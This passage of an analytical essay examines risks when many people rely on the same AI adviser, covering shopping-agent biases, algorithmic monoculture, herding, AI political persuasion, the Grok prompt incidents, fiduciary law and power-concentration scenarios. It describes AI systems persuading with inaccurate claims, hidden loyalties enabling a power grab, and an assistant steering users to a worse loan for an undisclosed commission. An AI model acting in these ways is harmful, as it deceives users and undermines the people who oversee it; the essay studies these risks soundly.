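The models also agreed on the United States as a travel destination. On four of the other five topics, two of the three had the same favourite. On average across all ten topics, each model put its favourite in the top five in 70 to 76 per cent of answers.

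A shared favourite isn't necessarily a mistake. Few companies make smartphones, so a list of five that left out Samsung would be odd. The tilt towards American companies and universities is harder to defend. GPT-4o's lists contained about nine American universities for every European one, although a well-known world ranking had five European and four American universities in its top ten. Gemini included Verizon, an American phone company, in 88 per cent of its answers about telecoms, even though the researchers sent their questions from Sweden. They wrote in English and gave no location, so it is understandable to guess that the user was American. But an assistant that makes this guess produces a correlated error, because it gives bad advice to all its other users at once.

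The audit dates from March 2025, and all three models are now old. It also counts names on a list, not purchases. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring purchases in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which had AI agents shop in a mock online store. In each trial, an agent saw eight real Amazon products in random positions and had to buy one for "a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25 per cent of the time. None of the agents ever bought certain stapler brands.

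These differences between models would make a market with several popular agents less uniform than a market with one. But they also make a manufacturer's sales depend on which agent people use. If all of Claude's shoppers moved to one of the other two agents, the watch would lose about 44 per cent of its sales to those shoppers without any change in its price or quality. Sales can also shift when no one switches agents. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row.

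A product's position on the page had a large effect on all three agents' choices. Claude chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and was about five times as likely to choose the same product when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much. People also favour products near the top of a page, but Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether agents are more biased than people.

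The agents also preferred products with more reviews. A product that agents recommend will sell more and collect more reviews, which may make agents more likely to recommend it again. A small early advantage could therefore grow even if the products were equally good.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". One danger is that everyone fails together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

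In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to a firm. The firm's own judgement ranks the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8 per cent of the time. Under one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, in which small mistakes are more likely than large ones, a firm can expect to gain the following amounts.

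| | The other firm uses its own judgement | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own judgement | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with $61,800 each, less than the $62,100 each would have had if neither had used it.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on the same ranking, which may be wrong. If the firms rank candidates independently, a candidate whom the first firm underrated is assessed again. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people. After choosing the first, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and make a new ranking than to hire the runner-up from the old one.

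The loss in this example is only about half of one per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5 per cent of the time. The other losses Kleinberg and Raghavan report are also small where they can be expressed as a proportion: about 4 per cent in one example with two firms, and 0.551 against 0.552 in one with three. They show that larger losses are possible, but also that monoculture does no harm under some other assumptions about how rankings go wrong. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related model of a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

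Averages can hide serious harm to individuals, though. A candidate whom one firm misjudges can apply to another, but if all the firms use the same algorithm, the same mistake may shut that person out of every job.

The argument also depends on scarcity, since two firms cannot hire the same person. It applies poorly to headphones, because a factory can make more of them, but better to a household looking for a flat in a new city. If every newcomer's assistant recommends the same ten flats, most newcomers will waste time on flats that are already taken, while good flats that the assistants overlooked stand empty.

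### Herding in financial markets

Correlated decisions can do more damage in finance because selling lowers prices, which can lead others to sell. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond. If two sell after bad news and others buy because they think the bond is now cheap, the price may fall only a little. If all ten sell because they use the same model, they have to find buyers for $10 billion among the remaining investors, and the falling price may cause the model to recommend selling more.

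The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and behave alike in a crisis, although AI could also make markets more efficient. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, said that reliance on the same models and specialised hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

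Investors can crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a small number of hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. When war broke out in the Middle East, some of them abandoned shared positions. Hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21 per cent, and this selling amplified the rise in interest rates. The market kept working, but the committee warned that such crowding makes a disorderly sell-off more likely.

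The evidence on AI so far consists of warnings and research plans. The committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) says that the Bank and its foreign counterparts are working on simulations to learn when AI trading agents would herd, and may also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would prevent herding. When the Financial Stability Board (2026) met in June, the danger it highlighted from powerful new models was cyberattacks.

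These institutions are mostly concerned with banks and funds, but household advisers could create the same problem. If two million households each held $50,000 in shares and followed advice to sell a tenth of their holdings, they would sell $10 billion worth. For now, the delay between advice and action probably offers some protection by spreading out sales, though agents with permission to trade would remove that delay. In the browsing records described earlier, only about 2 per cent of product recommendations led to a visit to the product's page within a day.

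### What an adviser can charge sellers

When many buyers follow an adviser, its endorsement is valuable to sellers, and an experiment by Allouah and colleagues suggests how valuable. When they gave a product an "Overall Pick" badge, which online shops use to endorse products, the chance that an AI buyer would choose it rose from 10 per cent to 24 per cent with Claude, 20 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 43 per cent with Gemini. Their estimates imply that a seller with the badge could charge 65 per cent more without losing sales when GPT-4.1 is the buyer.

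A seller of $50 headphones could therefore charge about $82 with the badge, and would pay up to $32 a sale for it. If whoever awarded the badge charged the full $32, the seller would gain nothing, and buyers would pay $82 for the same headphones. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the agent would respond to a large price rise as it did to the smaller changes in the experiment. The figures for Claude and Gemini were higher, at 92 and 138 per cent.

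A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being selected by AI agents from 10 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. This is good for buyers in one way, because the agents discounted advertising, but it also gives sellers a reason to seek unlabelled forms of influence, such as rewriting product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a description without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. If all sellers did the same, the gains might cancel out and leave each with the cost of constant rewriting.

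Some operators also run their own shops. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, report that Amazon's Shop Direct now shows more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me agent can purchase tens of millions of them for the user. This gives small merchants access to Amazon's customers, although Amazon may still gain from the self-preferencing described earlier.

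The same control over buyers can force prices down. Suppose a single company charges $100 for a product that costs $40 to make and is worth $100 to each buyer. One shopper who refuses to pay more than $70 goes without. If an adviser followed by most shoppers refuses on their behalf, the seller does better to charge $70 than to lose them. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations in this way to lower a monopolist's price. The strategy works only if the adviser will reject a price of $80, even though buying at that price would leave the user $20 better off. It also requires a large following, so a dominant adviser that is loyal to its users could get them better prices than many small advisers could.

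### Who keeps the savings?

Better product recommendations do not always lead to lower prices. Guo and colleagues model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales, while AI can also find the third elsewhere. In one version of the model, an AI assistant recommends the best two products for each shopper, who then chooses between them, and in the other an AI agent chooses the best one for the shopper. Neither favours the platform's own products, so favouritism cannot explain any harm to shoppers.

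The assistant can weaken competition because a seller who charges everyone the same price may not gain by lowering it for the extra shoppers the assistant brings. Suppose the maker of the middle product sells to 100 people at $50, and the assistant now also shows it to 40 bargain hunters who would pay $35. Cutting the price to $35 would bring in $4,900 instead of $5,000, so the maker keeps the higher price.

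Some shoppers can lose even when prices fall. Suppose someone used to pay $60 for a high-quality product worth $100 to them, which left them $40 better off. With the assistant, that product costs only $55, but the assistant also shows them a middle-quality one that is worth $80 to them and costs $42. The two products now look similar and the $13 price difference stands out, so the shopper buys the cheaper one. They end up only $38 better off, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and the best choice had become cheaper. An agent that chose for the shopper would avoid this mistake, but because it gives full weight to quality, makers of better products may be able to raise their prices. The AI design the platform prefers can benefit both the platform and its customers, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense, depending on the circumstances.

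In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated car-rental markets to study people who have no assistant. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies in 30 markets. The companies charged a daily rate below cost and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and a pre-ticked extra that customers could cancel online. Half the renters then received assistants that could cancel the extra for them.

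This kind of pricing could hurt people who don't have an assistant. If fees bring in $10 a customer and half the customers stop paying them, the companies need another $5 a day from everyone to break even. People without an assistant would then pay both the fees and the higher rate. Huang and Xiao first ran a simpler model without language models, which predicted that these people would end up paying $3.60 more a day.

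In the full simulation, renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day while the companies' prices stayed fixed, and $8.70 once the companies could respond. The companies raised their daily rates by about $4.40 but also cut their fees, which helped renters without assistants too. Overall, renters without assistants paid an average of $0.40 more a day, with a margin of error from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. They paid $1.71 more a day in the first ten markets but $0.28 less in the next twenty, so results from a few simulated markets can easily mislead.

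The simulated renters were also unlike real ones. They read the terms and conditions on 82.5 per cent of days, whereas human shoppers who were tracked read them between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time. On about one day in seven, the simulated renters never finished booking a car and had to pay $120 for taxis. Preventing these failed bookings accounted for $3.70 of the $8.70 saving. Most people who need a rental car manage to book one, so the $5.00 that came from lower bills is probably a better guide to what an assistant could save them. When Huang and Xiao changed how the companies set their fees, the effect on people without assistants changed too, so whether such people lose out may depend more on how sellers set fees than on how good the assistants are.

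Sellers may also learn to exploit an agent's remaining mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had an AI buyer choose between two invented subscription services with complicated fees. It made the best choice 84 per cent of the time with a calculator, but only 69 per cent of the time when it instead had a verified total price for each service. Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions the sellers would choose in response. In the worst outcome for buyers, they gained 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still cost its user a lot if sellers charge most in the cases it gets wrong. However, the result depends heavily on which contracts are sampled. When Ning repeated the calculation with different samples, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34. The study also doesn't show that real sellers would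 find the cases the agent gets wrong.

There is much less evidence from real markets. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment in a real marketplace, in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price from the start eliminated most of the overpayment caused by fees added later. This is good evidence that such a tool can help its users, but it doesn't show what happens to other shoppers once many people have one. They also cite research on a real fee regulation, after which sellers recovered about two-thirds of the lost revenue by raising headline prices. The simulated rental companies recovered a little over half, so this part of the simulation is at least plausible.

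Sellers use algorithms too. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. If every station's algorithm sets the same high price, an agent that finds the cheapest petrol in town saves its user very little.

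## Could control of a popular adviser become political power?

An adviser that can shift millions of purchases might also be able to shift votes. Its operator could gain political power by changing what voters think, by influencing what officials decide, or by supplying a service that a government can't do without. Researchers have studied the effect on voters in large experiments, but there is much less evidence about officials and governments.

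### Changing voters' minds

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with it. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average shift at 2 to 3 points in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and report that about a third of it remained a month later. They say a realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising is less than one percentage point.

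The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted ratings by about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump in 2024, and probably fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

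*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied policies instead of candidates, using 76,977 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

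These experiments also show how an operator could make its adviser more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the later stage of their training, were 3.5 points apart. Models were most persuasive when instructed to offer plenty of facts and evidence, although the facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

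Information about the user never added more than one point to the models' persuasiveness, much less than many people fear. The models had only a few personal details and the person's stated opinion, so an assistant that remembers years of conversations might be more persuasive. Small developers can also build persuasive models. With extra training of this kind, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A leading operator's main political advantage is therefore probably its audience.

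### Better than a professional, but not for long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with skilled human persuaders. Both tried to change strangers' minds about British policies in typed conversations lasting about 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
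| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their main disadvantage seems to have been speed. They took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about as well as accurate ones.

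When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance.

Unlike a canvasser, an adviser can return to the subject every month. Suppose each conversation moves a voter by 3 points and a third of any shift survives to the next month. The total approaches 3 + 1 + 1/3 + … = 4.5 points. If the conversations stop, the effect drops to 1.5 points after a month and 0.5 after two. On these assumptions, repetition increases the effect but doesn't make it permanent. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

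Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. A chatbot's effect on what people think of a candidate may therefore not predict its effect on whether they vote.

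### How far could one adviser move an election?

To affect an election, an adviser has to reach voters as well as persuade them. Suppose 30 per cent of voters use the same adviser, a tenth of those discuss the election with it, and it moves them by 2 points on average. Across all voters, the shift is

0.30 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.06 points.

If half of the adviser's users discuss the election with it and their average shift is 4 points, the total shift across all voters is 0.6 points. In the table, each point represents one voter in a hundred changing sides.

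| Users who discuss the election with it | Average shift among them | Shift across all voters | Votes that change sides out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 0.06 points | 6,000 |
| 50% | 4 points | 0.6 points | 60,000 |
| 50% | 10 points | 1.5 points | 150,000 |

Each vote that changes sides narrows the leader's margin by two votes. In a two-candidate race, the smallest effect here could reverse only a lead of less than 0.12 percentage points, while a shift of 0.6 points could reverse a lead of almost 1.2. But this conversion from preference points to votes is rough, because someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a preference scale will probably vote the same way as before.

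The top row is probably closest to present behaviour. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reported a survey of 1,220 people in which 10 per cent said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice about the election. The share was 17.2 per cent among people under 35 and 5.9 per cent among those 55 or over, so the overall share may grow as today's young people get older.

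The calculation also assumes that the adviser pushes everyone in the same direction. Most people who ask about an election want to know where the parties stand, and an operator that answered them all with 14 minutes of campaigning would attract attention. Advisers from rival companies could push in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out. An operator would have the best chance of changing the result in a very close election, especially one on an unfamiliar question, such as a ballot measure.

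### Bad voting advice without a motive

An adviser can affect an election even when its operator has no political aim. The Dutch data protection authority tested this shortly before the October 2025 election. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat for voting advice, using 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It then compared their answers with those of two established Dutch voting guides, which match people to parties through a questionnaire.

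Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases. One chatbot chose them more than 80 per cent of the time. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at about 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The published results mention eleven parties, so an adviser that matched each profile to that profile's own party would have named these two at most 18 per cent of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended some of the other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to a voter who agreed with them completely.

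Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the problem to how chatbots work and doesn't accuse the companies of favouring any party. Its project manager suggested that a chatbot picks a party that fits the user's side of politics and seems like a safe choice. The two parties the chatbots recommended most were also those forecasters expected to win the most seats, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits less well with the chatbots' frequent recommendation of JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

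Even so, such errors could decide a seat. Suppose 10 per cent of Dutch voters ask a chatbot and a fifth of those follow its first choice. Suppose also that it sends 56 per cent of them to the two favourites, when a good adviser would send 30 per cent. The two parties then gain 0.10 × 0.20 × 26 = 0.52 per cent of the national vote, or about three-quarters of a seat in the 150-seat parliament.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. On a questionnaire for election candidates, all the models came out in the centre or left of centre. Yet when the researchers asked for advice on behalf of invented voters, the models recommended three Danish parties too often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. A model's own answers on policy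 are therefore a poor guide to which parties it will recommend. The researchers gave the models no extra background information, so an assistant that searches the web might do better.

A chatbot designed for voters could be useful. Before the German election of February 2025, researchers launched Wahl.Chat, which draws on party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't answer their question. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien also quote a researcher who found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot for political questions and feel better informed afterwards. A chatbot that explains what a party means by "nitrogen reduction" helps voters decide for themselves, and they can check the explanation against the manifesto.

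### When an operator changes the answers

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly a change in a product's instructions can affect its political answers. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten its review of changes.

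Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok too likely to echo users' extremist posts. If xAI's accounts are right, neither episode was a company plan to influence voters. But the May episode shows that one person with access to the system prompt could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics.

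Users soon noticed because the answers were bizarre and Grok had posted them in public. Most people consult an adviser in private, where they can't compare their answer with anyone else's. In the e-book experiment, most people missed the sales pitch when the AI just described one option more warmly than another. A political slant of that kind would probably last much longer than Grok's did.

An operator can also influence politics by choosing whom its adviser helps. Suppose one campaign wants a new tax on AI companies and another opposes it, and both use the same model to write to voters. If the model writes lively letters against the tax and cautious ones in favour, the operator gains an advantage even though both sides have equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also point out that cheap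 AI persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. A campaign that runs a downloadable model on its own computers would depend less on the supplier's cooperation.

### Advising the people who decide

Politicians ask chatbots for advice too. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat for a second opinion. Records released earlier that year under Britain's freedom-of-information law showed that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither case shows that a chatbot changed a government decision.

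An adviser needs far fewer conversations to influence policy through officials than to influence an election. In a parliament of 100 members, a bill that would pass by 51 votes to 49 fails if two of its supporters change their minds. The adviser can also influence a minister who never speaks to it. If a civil servant uses it to prepare a briefing with three options, the minister chooses among the three and may not learn that a fourth existed. The minister then has formal authority, but whatever produced the list has much of the real authority.

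Officials should be harder to persuade than the public because they know more about policy and have staff who can check claims, but the evidence suggests that knowledge gives only limited protection. In the experiments that compared AI with debaters and lay persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These listeners were members of the public, however, and a minister who has spent years on a subject may be much harder to persuade.

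Governments also rely on several people to look for mistakes, which works best when those people don't all use the same source. Suppose a minister, a department and an opposition party each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a bill. If they work independently, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three instead rely only on the same AI adviser, which misses 10 per cent of flaws, each is less likely to miss the flaw, but all three miss it 10 per cent of the time, more than twelve times as often as before. They would do better to keep doing their own work and use the adviser as a fourth check.

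### When a government depends on its supplier

A government that uses AI in its daily work faces the same switching costs as a bank, but more people suffer if the service stops. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 benefit claims a week. It adopts an AI system and cuts its staff until they could handle only 2,000 a week without it. The supplier then gives 11 weeks' notice that it will end the service, about what OpenAI first gave the coding tool Cursor, but the agency needs 26 weeks to install a replacement. During the 15-week gap, 8,000 claims a week would go unprocessed, creating a backlog of 120,000 claims.

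Even if the supplier never threatens to leave, ministers who know about the 120,000 claims could hesitate to tax it heavily or investigate its conduct, much as they might with a bank whose failure would damage the economy. That hesitation would give the company influence over policy without it having to change the adviser's answers.

The main objection is that governments are usually stronger than their suppliers. They can change the law, and they are often customers that a company doesn't want to lose. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 supports this view, because Anthropic obeyed an American government order it had objected to.

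This is less reassuring for everyone outside the United States. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it because of another country's decision. Such a ministry depends on both the company and its home government. It could protect itself by keeping enough trained staff, paying for a second supplier or running a downloadable model on its own servers. All three cost money every year and may look wasteful until something goes wrong.

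### Could the power become permanent?

A company that influences one election may lose that influence before the next, and a government can replace a supplier when its contract ends. Researchers have proposed several ways lasting lock-in could still happen, based on different assumptions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could lead people to slowly lose influence over the systems that run society, to the point of an existential catastrophe. This could happen without a coup, a hostile AI or even a sudden advance in technology. A government has practical reasons to keep its citizens healthy and educated while it needs their work and taxes. If AI systems did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, those reasons would weaken. Companies and countries that kept people in charge might also fall behind competitors that didn't.

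AI advisers would contribute to the loss of human influence over politics by taking over decisions as well as work. A voter who asks an adviser how to vote, or a minister who asks one how to govern, may get a better answer than they would have reached alone. But if almost everyone does this, human judgement has less effect on the result, even though elections and political offices still exist.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs would still have votes, and they could elect a government that taxed or restricted AI long before they lost all influence. Wars, financial crises or chip shortages could also interrupt the process.

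A defender can reply that voters would have to recognise the cause and agree on a remedy, and might be asking AI advisers about both. A country could also fear losing out to its rivals if it alone restricted AI. These replies show only that a correction might fail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can manage the risk if they anticipate it, but expect this to take international coordination and extensive regulation.

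A small group could also deliberately seize power and hold it permanently, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems did those people's jobs, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer human supporters. The danger would be greater if some systems had hidden loyalties to a particular person or group.

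Controlling a popular chatbot is a long way from holding political power. A company whose app recommends mortgages doesn't command an army, and if it tried to turn its customers into a political force, it would face competitors, courts and the state's security services. A large audience could still help it gain money, public sympathy and a place inside government offices. The argument that it could gain political power is much stronger if it also supplies the AI that runs the police or the armed forces, but that argument has little to do with whether households rely on a single adviser.

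A belief can become entrenched even if nobody seeks power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and learn again from users whose beliefs they have strengthened. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

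A simplified example shows how the loop could work. Suppose people are 60 per cent confident in a false claim, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A model learns from them and expresses the same confidence. If people mistake its answer for independent evidence, then under Bayes' rule they should multiply the two odds, giving 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69 per cent confidence. The next model learns from these more confident people, and so on. Suppose also that evidence against the claim arrives in each round and halves the odds.

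| Round | No contrary evidence | Contrary evidence from round 1 | Contrary evidence from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 53% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 39% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 17% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2% | 84% |

People soon give up the false belief if the evidence arrives from the start, but if it arrives one round late, their confidence keeps rising despite the evidence. This happens once the odds they give the belief exceed 2 to 1, or 67 per cent confidence, because squaring the odds then adds more confidence than halving them removes.

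Real people don't treat every chatbot answer as new evidence, and developers train models on scientific papers and news as well as on users' opinions. If people discounted the model's answer because it repeated what they already thought, their confidence would stay at 60 per cent until the evidence lowered it. The persuasion experiments are also mildly reassuring, because opinions moved most of the way back after the conversations ended, although in the loop the conversations continue indefinitely.

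Qiu and colleagues report what they call the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. This falls far short of showing that a population will converge on a falsehood. They describe the balance between the loop and the forces that encourage people to explore new ideas as an open problem. Competition between advisers would weaken the loop if the advisers learned from different people and sources. If they all learned from the same public text, which increasingly includes one another's answers, a user who switched to a rival might just get the same belief in different words.

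## What does the law require of an AI adviser?

The legal duties of an AI adviser's operator depend on the country and on what the assistant does. The law gives some advisers much less freedom than others to profit at a client's expense. A trustee must put the client first, while a shopkeeper only has to avoid misleading customers.

Suppose a British household wants to borrow £10,000 over five years to repair its roof. It tells an assistant its income and debts and asks which loan to take. The assistant has found a suitable loan at 7 per cent, but recommends one at 9 per cent from a lender that pays the assistant's operator £200 per customer. It doesn't mention the payment. The household takes the recommended loan and pays about £570 more in interest than it would have at 7 per cent.

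### What a fiduciary owes

Lange divides fiduciary duty into loyalty, care, good faith and candour. In the loan example, loyalty would forbid choosing the lender for its commission, and care would require comparing the rates competently. Good faith would require honestly trying to serve the household, and candour would require telling it about the £200. An adviser can breach these duties without causing any loss. Secretly taking the commission could have been disloyal even if the sponsored loan had been the cheapest.

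Some people owe a fiduciary duty because of their position, such as trustees and, in the United States, registered investment advisers. In other cases, a court considers whether one person undertook to act for another, who reasonably relied on that undertaking. A general-purpose chatbot fits none of the established positions, so a household would have to persuade a court that the chatbot's operator had undertaken to act for the household.

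A case about car loans suggests how hard it could be to hold an AI adviser to a fiduciary duty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders owed the customers no such duty. It reasoned that the dealers were pursuing their own interests as sellers and had not undertaken to put the customers first. One customer still won under a separate law on unfair credit relationships, partly because the commission was 55 per cent of the total charge for his credit.

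Customers know that a car dealer is trying to sell them a car, whereas operators usually present their assistants as being on the user's side. This difference weakens any argument that an operator that takes commissions is in the same position as the dealers.

### Should developers owe the duty?

Lange's case for imposing the duty on developers depends on this difference. He argues that developers invite users to rely on them when they design an assistant to seem attentive to users' interests. That invitation can amount to an undertaking even if the terms of service deny it. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant gives sensitive advice, asks for personal information and encourages people to return over a long period. On his account, a developer would normally have given an undertaking to someone who has used its general-purpose assistant for months and told it about their circumstances.

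Lange would assign each duty to whichever company controls the relevant choice. A developer would be responsible for biased training, for example, and a bank for a biased system prompt it wrote. Responsibility for agents could still be hard to divide. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that the developer, the deploying company or the user may decide how much an agent does without approval. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, would owe the duty when people run a downloadable model on their own computers.

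The duty would apply to more than commissions. Lange argues that a developer may have a conflict of interest if it trains an assistant to increase user satisfaction or the time users spend with it, as the earlier findings on flattery suggest. The developer would then have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise its effect or stop the activity. In the loan example, the operator could refuse commissions or keep the commission data away from everything that affects the recommendation.

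A human adviser who breaks a fiduciary duty, or duty to act in the client's interest, can face regulatory penalties, a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that this duty "has no teeth" when the adviser can't suffer such consequences (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*).

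An AI model can't pay a fine or lose a licence, but its operator can. Lo's argument is therefore a good reason to make the operator liable, but it gives little reason to think that AI advice can never meet the fiduciary standard. His own group is trying to build a model that meets it, which he plans to train on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial misconduct and release for free. This training could teach the model to recognise disloyal advice, but someone would still have to compensate users when it failed.

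### Can a company serve two masters?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that such companies already owe duties to their shareholders. If a company earns money by exploiting users' data and attention, loyalty to users could require it to abandon its business. To avoid this, a court might interpret the duty so loosely that it changed little. Khan and Pozen also worried that the reassuring label could draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as limiting companies' market power or changing how they make money.

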